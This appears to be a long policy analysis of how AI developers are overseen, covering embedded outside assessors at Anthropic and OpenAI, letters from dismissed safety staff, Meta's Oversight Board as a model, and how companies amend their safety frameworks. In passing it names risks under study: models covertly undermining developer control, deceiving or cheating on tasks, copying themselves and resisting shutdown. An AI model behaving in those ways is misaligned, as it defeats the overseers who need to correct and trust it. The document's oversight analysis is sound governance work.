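In autumn 2026 both companies began giving outside evaluators desks and access to internal systems, starting with Anthropic. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an October 15 announcement that six METR staff were getting company hardware, office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic kept no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

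A company without a veto over a report can still remove evidence from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its overall conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

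Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside experts' verdicts are a poor substitute for the evidence itself. Accountants can audit a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. An assessor's conclusion is therefore largely a judgment, and other researchers need the underlying evidence to challenge it. Anthropic's reason for redacting is also serious, particularly when the evidence concerns ways of making AI research faster. An oversight body bound by confidentiality can avoid part of this conflict because it can read the full text without giving it to competitors, but it can't give the wider field the evidence that Cotra wants published.

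OpenAI's program took longer. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

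| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and many transcripts |
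| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Three of the four assessments deal directly with training, and Transluce's includes an unreleased model, so the program covers much of what a review at launch would miss. METR may set its own priorities within the agreed run. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the extra help. He thought all four were good choices but that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

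Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

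Conversations with staff are another weak point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, interviews show assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships, that the industry had no standards yet for such work, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

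Publication rules limit how Apollo can use what employees say. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish a finding based on a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material but may not object merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits in public as essential.

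Under the program, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The arrangement gives the committee a regular source of technical evidence that management did not write, which it has apparently lacked. The committee may also be the only oversight body that learns some of the results, because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models. A launch trigger would never bring those models to the committee's attention.

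### Letters from inside

Employees may know about a problem before it appears in any report. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on, and Wang had co-led the program on safety cases. The week after they were dismissed, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

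The dispute concerned confidential information. The three denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside organizations as part of their jobs, at a time when OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had originally been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and still had it because the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also mentioned rumors about a board-level memo, an allegation that OpenAI had never put to them.

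OpenAI's case rests on its duty to protect confidential material, and a company investigating its own security failure had good reason to be strict. Korbak and colleagues were defending their own conduct, so their letter cannot establish whether the dismissals were fair. Their warning about fear among the staff does not depend on whether they were, because employees who are unsure which outside contacts could get them fired will probably avoid all of them, and may hesitate to approach the committee too.

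The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to honor its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back, but they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The November agreements kept METR on, but the list of approved employees gave the assessors less freedom to talk to staff than the letter had called for.

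## Binding rulings and policy advice: Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. They can challenge Meta's decision to take down their post or to leave up a post they reported. Meta therefore can't keep an eligible case from the board by not referring it.

Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law, but it does not have to follow the board's advice on its general content rules.

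The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows it, when reviewing a case, to ask Meta for information, interpret Meta's content rules, order Meta to allow or remove a post, and uphold or reverse a designation, such as a finding that a video needs a warning screen. The board must explain its decisions in writing. It can also give opinions on content policy, but the charter rules out any further powers.

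### One case from appeal to ruling

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The video was apparently an AI fake, and the sound did not quite match her face. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported the video, then appealed to Meta when it was left up. No human at Meta reviewed it at either stage. The other person then appealed to the board.

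Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), users have 15 days after Meta's final decision to submit a case. A committee of board members then has up to 90 days to decide whether to take it, and a majority of the full board can overrule the committee. The board can hear only a few of the appeals it receives. It favors cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to its *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*.

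The board announced the councillor's case on May 21, 2026, and took public comments for two weeks. When the board raised the video with Meta, the company finally examined it and concluded that it broke no rule and needed no AI label.

A standard case goes to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region most affected. The board's staff assign panelists at random where possible and do not publish the panelists' names. The panel receives a statement from the user, along with Meta's history of the case and the reasons for its decision, and can consult outside experts. Panelists may not abstain. The full board then reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

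On September 17 the board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. The majority thought the video accused refugees in general of serious sexual crimes, while Meta had read it as referring only to some refugees. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection.

Members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label, some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed it as misinformation. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the board publishes all these views, so readers can see where members were closely divided.

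Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling. But the board took 119 days to rule after announcing the case, longer than its 90-day target, and by then the fake had been online for about ten months.

Meta can refer cases too, if they are "significant and difficult", and the board decides whether to accept them. In the best-known referral, in 2021, Meta asked whether to ban Donald Trump permanently after the Capitol riot. The board handed that decision back to Meta, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a review of the board's first five years. In an emergency, the board's co-chairs can accept a case for expedited review, which takes at most 30 days and skips the vote of the full board. The board can also issue a short summary decision when Meta admits a mistake and reverses it after the board takes an interest in the case.

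### Recommendations and the duty to answer

The ruling on the councillor's video came with advice about Meta's rules. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. The majority in the councillor's case wanted more frequent high-risk labels, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and more measures to limit the spread of such content. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to recommendations.

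An earlier case is an example of such a response. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The board took the case that November and asked Meta who was behind the page. This led Meta to investigate and disable three accounts, which removed both the page and the video. In March 2026 the board ruled that the video should have carried a High Risk AI label, but by then the post was gone and Meta could not label it.

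The board attached seven recommendations to that ruling, and Meta answered on May 8, a day before the deadline. Mansour, a co-chair of the board, reviewed the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It said its existing crisis procedures already covered the recommendation to stop relying on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation. It said it had partly implemented three more, on better detection tools, watermarks, and data showing where a picture or video came from. Meta was still assessing the last two, on using high-risk labels more often and on explaining the penalties for users who don't disclose AI content.

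Mansour complained that Meta had been assessing a few older recommendations for more than two years. The duty to respond has a deadline, but a company can meet it by saying it hasn't decided yet. A stricter rule would also set a date for the final answer.

### What the 75 percent includes

Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. They cite the board's own estimate that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part.

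That figure may overstate the board's influence. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar one, 74% of 317 recommendations, which includes those Meta has implemented, those still in progress, and those that Meta "reports as work it already does". The board's advice may have changed nothing in the last group.

Meta's count is looser still. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share at 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but this includes those whose feasibility the company was only exploring. In the Haifa case, four of the seven recommendations would count as adopted under the board's definition and at least five under Meta's, although Meta had not newly carried out any of them in full.

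The appendix to Meta's report for late 2025 gives a narrower count, covering the current status of 89 recommendations. Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, and planned no further updates on two. About a quarter were complete, but the list leaves out most of the 326, so it doesn't show the rate for the board's whole history. Meta also assigns these labels itself. The board publishes its own test of completion with each recommendation. For the watermarks, for example, it wants a report on how consistently Meta's AI tools attach them.

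Some of the advice has had an effect. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the board's guidance with making notices more specific for users whose posts Meta takes down after a government complaint. Over one year, Meta's notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. A change like this affects many more people than an order about one video.

### How far a ruling on one post reaches

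After a ruling, Meta must check whether identical content "with parallel context" remains on its platforms, and must treat that content the same way if Meta judges this to be technically and operationally feasible. The rule would cover exact copies of the councillor's video posted for the same purpose, but a new fake that showed her saying something different would need a separate decision.

The board treats its past rulings as "highly persuasive" when the facts and rules are similar. Meta promises only that these rulings will inform its policy work. It can rewrite a rule after the board has interpreted it, so a precedent lasts only as long as Meta keeps the rule.

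Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor and one of the board's co-chairs, told Platformer it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that individual rulings mean much by themselves. In his view, a case is useful mainly when the board connects it to a wider problem. On that view, the board's advisory work matters more than its binding rulings, and the rulings are weak evidence of its power.

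### Ranking systems and Meta's AI products

The board cannot order Meta to change the systems that rank and recommend posts, but it can make recommendations about them when a case raises the issue. In the Haifa case, some members thought a warning label was not enough and wanted Meta to demote such videos or stop recommending them during armed conflicts. Ranking could also come up when Meta asks for policy advice. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects First Policy Advisory Opinion Request to Review* (2021) describes the board's guidance as an important contribution to the company's policy process, which covers major changes to News Feed ranking.

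The board's reach over AI depends on whether the output is posted. It can rule on an AI-generated video that someone shares on Facebook, and it has recommended that Meta put invisible watermarks on everything its own AI tools create. It can't review a private chat with one of Meta's AI characters, because the bylaws exclude messages, along with all content on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct. The charter also gives the board no power to review a decision to train or release an AI model.

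Platformer criticized the board for staying silent in 2025 when reports emerged that Meta's policies had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" role-play with children. Meta denies or disputes much of what Platformer accused it of that year. The board had no case to decide under its charter, but the charter did not require members to stay silent. Carozza agreed they had room to speak more generally and thought the habit of acting like a court had held them back.

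The board's remit can grow if Meta agrees. In late 2025 the board, which had previously dealt with individual posts, took its first case about Meta's practice of disabling whole accounts. Meta can make new features and types of content available for review, and adding another service needs the agreement of both sides, so the board can't extend its authority to Meta's chatbots on its own. Meta can't remove an authority the bylaws have given the board unless two-thirds of the board's members consent.

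### The 2025 overhaul and the advice on community notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. It also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as property, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. These changes affected far more posts than the board could review. The board had no say in them, and the announcement took it by surprise, according to Platformer. Its first public statement welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking.

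The board returned to the changes in April, when it ruled on several cases and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board urged Meta to better enforce its rules on bullying and harassment. In two closely watched cases about anti-trans posts, a divided board upheld Meta's decisions to leave the posts up. By then, Meta had been committed to the new policies for more than three months. Even a company that obeys every ruling can leave its overseers to review policies it has already adopted if it doesn't have to consult them first.

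Meta can ask the board for a policy advisory opinion without waiting for a dispute over a post. The board may decline the request. If it accepts, Meta supplies background on the policy, and the board can bring in outside experts. Both the request and the opinion become public. Meta then puts the advice through its policy process and responds within 60 days. In 2021, when Meta asked about the privacy of home addresses, the limit was 30 days.

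Meta used this procedure for community notes, which let users add context to other people's posts. Meta had chosen notes to replace fact-checkers in the United States and wanted to introduce them in other countries. It asked the board which factors to consider in the rollout and how to weigh them. On March 26, the board warned that introducing notes everywhere could cause real harm in conflict zones, under repressive governments and in countries approaching elections (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

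This advice at least arrived before the worldwide expansion it concerned. But Meta had chosen the question, and the American decision was already more than a year old. Meta was also free to reject the advice. To influence policy regularly, an oversight body would need the right to hear about major changes in advance, whether or not management wanted its opinion.

### The Yoshino and Lemos proposal

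In July 2026, Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor at New York University, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian technology lawyer, proposed that frontier AI companies set up independent bodies similar to Meta's Oversight Board. These bodies would take specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company had kept to its stated values. Yoshino and Lemos support legislation but expect it to lag behind the technology.

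Their first requirement is an independent body of overseers representing different parts of the world. Some of its decisions must bind the company, and the company must respond publicly to its other advice. The company must not be able to punish the body for a decision by withdrawing money or penalizing members, and the body should control its own membership.

The second is a set of standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. The company can write them itself, for instance as a charter or a constitution for its models, if it commits to them in advance. The standards could also come from international human rights law, which Meta's board uses.

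The third is openness about what the body decides, how it decides and how the company responds. On this point they criticize Anthropic's trust, whose governing agreement is not public.

They also list minimum features for the new bodies. Meta's board has most of them, though not always in full.

| Minimum feature | Meta's Oversight Board |
| --- | --- |
| Irrevocable funding | Meta cannot take back money it has granted, but it decides on future grants |
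| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Three-year terms, up to nine years in total; removal only for breaking the code of conduct |
| Global representation | Members from seven world regions |
| Published, reasoned decisions | Yes, including dissents, but without the panel's names |
| A defined remit that can adapt to the company's changing challenges and duty to act | The charter lists the powers; most extensions depend on Meta |
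| A clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both | Seven days to carry out a ruling; 60 days to answer a recommendation |

Funding is the weakest point. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in May Meta added an undisclosed sum to the board's trust, after committing in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years. Members know that Meta will eventually have to decide whether to pay again. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that this makes them less willing to push back, because many would rather not lose "a very nice paycheck". She reluctantly gave the board a C but thought it had been worth creating, partly because it gave outside groups an open way to raise problems, where previously they had needed to know someone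 at Facebook.

An AI company could reduce the problem with an endowment large enough to keep the oversight body running if relations between the two broke down. Permanent funding would also make a bad oversight body harder to get rid of, so the terms of membership would matter more.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend an oversight arrangement that they help to run. The board may also want the work, since Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* notes that it has hinted at an interest in working with generative AI companies. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and they call their own board a work in progress. But their figures for decisions and adopted recommendations can't show that the same arrangement would work for AI models.

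### When a decision cannot be undone

Meta's board rules on posts that are online or that Meta has removed. A mistake can do lasting harm, as with a fake war video that hundreds of thousands of people have seen, but Meta can at least delete or restore a post. A company can also withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, although this does not undo an attack someone has carried out with its help. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies.

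A body that rules on releases would therefore have to rule before a model is released. Meta's decision on a post normally stands while the board deliberates, and even in urgent cases Meta chooses what to do in the meantime. For a dangerous model, the company should instead hold the release by default until the body has ruled. A mistaken delay costs money and keeps a useful product from people, but the launch can still go ahead later.

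The board's pace would be a problem at an AI company. Its standard procedure allows up to 90 days to select a case and aims for a decision within another 90. Even its 30-day expedited review would have been slightly too slow for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released four weeks after its first warning. An AI company's overseers would have to start work earlier or be able to make the company delay a release.

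Cases would also have to reach an AI company's oversight board differently. Millions of users can see a post and complain about it, but no outsider can appeal against a model that the company hasn't announced, so the board would need a rule for when a model must be referred to it. A developer launches few enough major models for one board to review them all, while Meta's board has to pick a handful of disputes from an enormous number.

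Meta may refuse the board's requests for extra information if it decides the board does not reasonably need it. An AI company with the same right could leave its overseers unable to judge a model's risk, because they would need far more information than a panel that can watch a short video for itself.

Human rights law also would not settle many release decisions. It gives Meta's board a developed method for judging whether a restriction on speech is necessary and proportionate, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much a model may assist someone attacking a power grid. A safety framework sets more specific thresholds, but the company usually writes it. Yoshino and Lemos would accept company-written standards only if the company could not easily abandon them.

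The public parts of the model are easier to transfer to AI companies. A company could give its overseers secure terms, publish their reasons with dangerous details removed, and answer their recommendations by a deadline. Rulings after the fact could work for smaller decisions that the company can correct, such as suspending a customer's account. Yoshino and Lemos cite Suzanne Nossel, another board member, who complains that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no means of enforcement and does not recognize users' rights. An independent panel could hear a user's complaint that Claude had broken the constitution, and Anthropic could correct the behavior in later versions.

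Such a panel would not stop a dangerous launch. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to be accountable for their most basic design decisions before a catastrophe, but they do not say whether the body they propose would have to approve a model before release.

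## Who may change a company's safety rules

An oversight body that decides individual cases applies rules that someone else can usually rewrite. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. The standard sets how well the company must protect its more dangerous models from theft. Before the change, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to stop. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

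On May 14, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that a model could meet it even if a skilled employee could steal the model. A day earlier, a reviewer would have had good grounds to reject a model with that weakness, even if it had no others. Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

The change may have been sensible. In the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It says these people would more probably bypass a model's safeguards than steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. But an oversight body that could review only individual cases could not have tested this reasoning, because the rule had already changed by the time a case reached it.

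### How the companies amend their frameworks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the change log. It also posts marked-up copies on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can see exactly what has changed, but they may not see it until the change is in force. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the trust's advice.

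The policy gives no general power to waive rules, but several of its promises are loose enough that Anthropic would seldom need such a power. The company calls its safety goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also regularly publishes risk reports on the dangers its models pose. If it describes a safeguard in one of these reports, it must either follow that description or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. It does not have to ask the board or the trust before departing from the description.

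The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. One official thus helps write the rules, interprets them and applies them. As checks, staff can report suspected violations to someone other than the officer, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the resulting decisions were good.

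OpenAI's procedure gives management more control. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the Preparedness Framework. The group approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm could occur and considers whether new evidence justifies recommending a change to the framework's text. OpenAI said when it published the current version that the company's leadership makes the final decisions. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right might well cover a rewrite of the framework, but only the unpublished contract could show whether it does. The framework includes a change log.

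In April 2025, OpenAI added the exception that lets it adjust its requirements after a competitor's release. Before then, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The same update moved some dangers to a lower tier. It split "model autonomy", which OpenAI had tracked as one category. The ability to speed up AI research remained a tracked category with formal thresholds, but a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources became a "research category" without thresholds, because OpenAI said it did not yet understand this danger well enough to measure it. Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the update, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

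OpenAI can also make standing rules without amending the framework. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI announced these significant policies in a blog post before it had rewritten the framework. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. An oversight body that could approve only formal amendments would have had no vote on these rules. They were stricter than the old ones, but a company could relax its practices in the same way.

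Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that set off an early warning for a dangerous ability needed a response plan, which one or more of three councils would approve: the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg; the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by senior executives; and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also reviewed how the company carried out the framework. All three councils are part of management, so none is independent.

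In its February 2025 text, Google DeepMind promised periodic reviews and said it expected substantial changes, but it did not specify who had to propose, approve or be consulted on an amendment. It published a new version that September. The company also warned in the February text that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI introduced its exception for competition in April 2025, and Anthropic followed in 2026 with a much larger change.

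### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that unconditional promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. For each danger, the policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

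Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even people backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings. It could complete all of these substantial measures and still not be able to make the argument it recommends.

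Anthropic justified the change by arguing that it could not control the overall risk alone. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

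Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances.

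The most serious objection is that the new promise lapses in a race, which is when the old one would have mattered most. Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions for a delay hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. Other developers can also use its argument. If every leading developer reserves the right to relax its rules because another might, each can cite the others as a reason not to stop.

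Anthropic dropped the strict promise when it was getting close to having to act on it, which did not help its case. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed an important threshold for AI research. But it also wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Any company might discover at that point that a promise was unworkable, but that is also when it would most want to be rid of the promise. Mowshowitz's comment about Anthropic in general, that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", fits this dispute.

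In Anthropic's defense, a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody, and it is more candid about that in its new policy. Risk reports must acknowledge significant danger even when Anthropic contributes little to it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this lets the company signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

The board made the decision to give up the strict rule. It consulted the trust, whose advice is not public. The board could have gone ahead even if the trustees had objected, although it would have known that the trust can replace most of its members. The rewrite replaced the rule with the "marginal risk" argument, which is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create. When Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must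 now explicitly approve the risk report.

### What the trust can do under the current policy

The trust may request an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.2, in force since April 29, 2026, introduced this power, and the current version, 3.4, keeps it. The trustees can ask for a public or private review of all or part of the report, and Anthropic has committed to carrying it out. Anthropic selects the reviewers but must consult the board and get the trust's approval. Reviewers need reasons to be candid and experience in testing for dangerous abilities. They and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

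The trust can also trigger an outside review of a risk report, a power that has received less attention. Anthropic must get such a review whenever a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide alone that a report is significantly redacted, so management cannot avoid a review by insisting that its cuts were minor.

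None of this gives the trust authority over the rules. A reviewer can report that Anthropic's reasoning is poor or recommend further precautions, but the company does not have to follow the recommendations. The review may also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's and the trust's.

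The vote on marginal risk is stronger because it gives the trust something like a veto over going ahead. Nothing else in the policy lets the trust hold back a model. But the vote is required only if the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role", and the policy doesn't say who decides that. The vote is also tied to risk reports, which appear every three to six months rather than with every release. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require the trust to approve that analysis.

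The board could also take all of these powers away, because it granted them by amending the policy and could amend the policy again after consulting the trust. An oversight body that votes on cases but is only consulted on rules can lose its vote if whoever writes the rules decides to remove it.

### Rewording a threshold

It can be hard to tell a clarification of a safety rule from a change to it. Anthropic, for example, has worded its threshold for AI that automates AI research in three ways since February. The original text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one year. In April the company specified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity.

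In the policy's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and their efficiency in using it each year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which the easy discoveries have run out and progress would have slowed to a threefold gain each year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate from what it would have been, because two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but progress is no faster than it used to be. This case does not cross the threshold under the July text, which requires the rate to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement, and that a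 steady overall pace could well continue without accelerating.

That is a reasonable definition. It also affects who gets to check the company. A model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold, and both the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report and the two promises to delay depend on that label. The July wording took effect a week before the date the August risk report applied to, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to escape a review, and METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

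On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. The company based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

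Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But together they leave it unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable", and so whether the duty to obtain an outside review applies yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally settle this question. The trust can avoid it by requesting a review, which it may do for any risk report, whether or not the models count as "highly capable".

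### Consultation, approval or a veto over weakening

Consultation is quick and leaves responsibility with the directors. It can improve a draft when they want advice, but has the least effect when they have already decided, as the February rewrite shows. Outsiders also can't tell whether the overseers objected. A duty to publish the overseers' advice and the directors' reply would help, and would do the company little harm beyond some embarrassment.

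Requiring the overseers to approve every change would give them real authority, but it could slow improvements. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026. Overseers who had to approve each one would need to understand a lot of technical detail, and might end up co-writing rules that they later had to enforce impartially. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its danger tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

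A third design would give the overseers a veto only over changes that weaken a rule. The company could add a safeguard immediately but would need the overseers' consent to remove one. Under a simple test, a change would weaken a rule if it could let any model, or any decision about a model, pass where it would have failed before or skip a check it would have faced. Most recent changes are easy to classify this way.

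| Change | Weaker under this test? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025: self-copying and resistance to shutdown lose their formal thresholds | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025: the ASL-3 standard excludes more insiders | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the promise to halt becomes conditional | Yes, although the same rewrite added risk reports |
| Anthropic, April 2026: the trust may request outside reviews | No |
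| Anthropic, July 2026: unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Yes |
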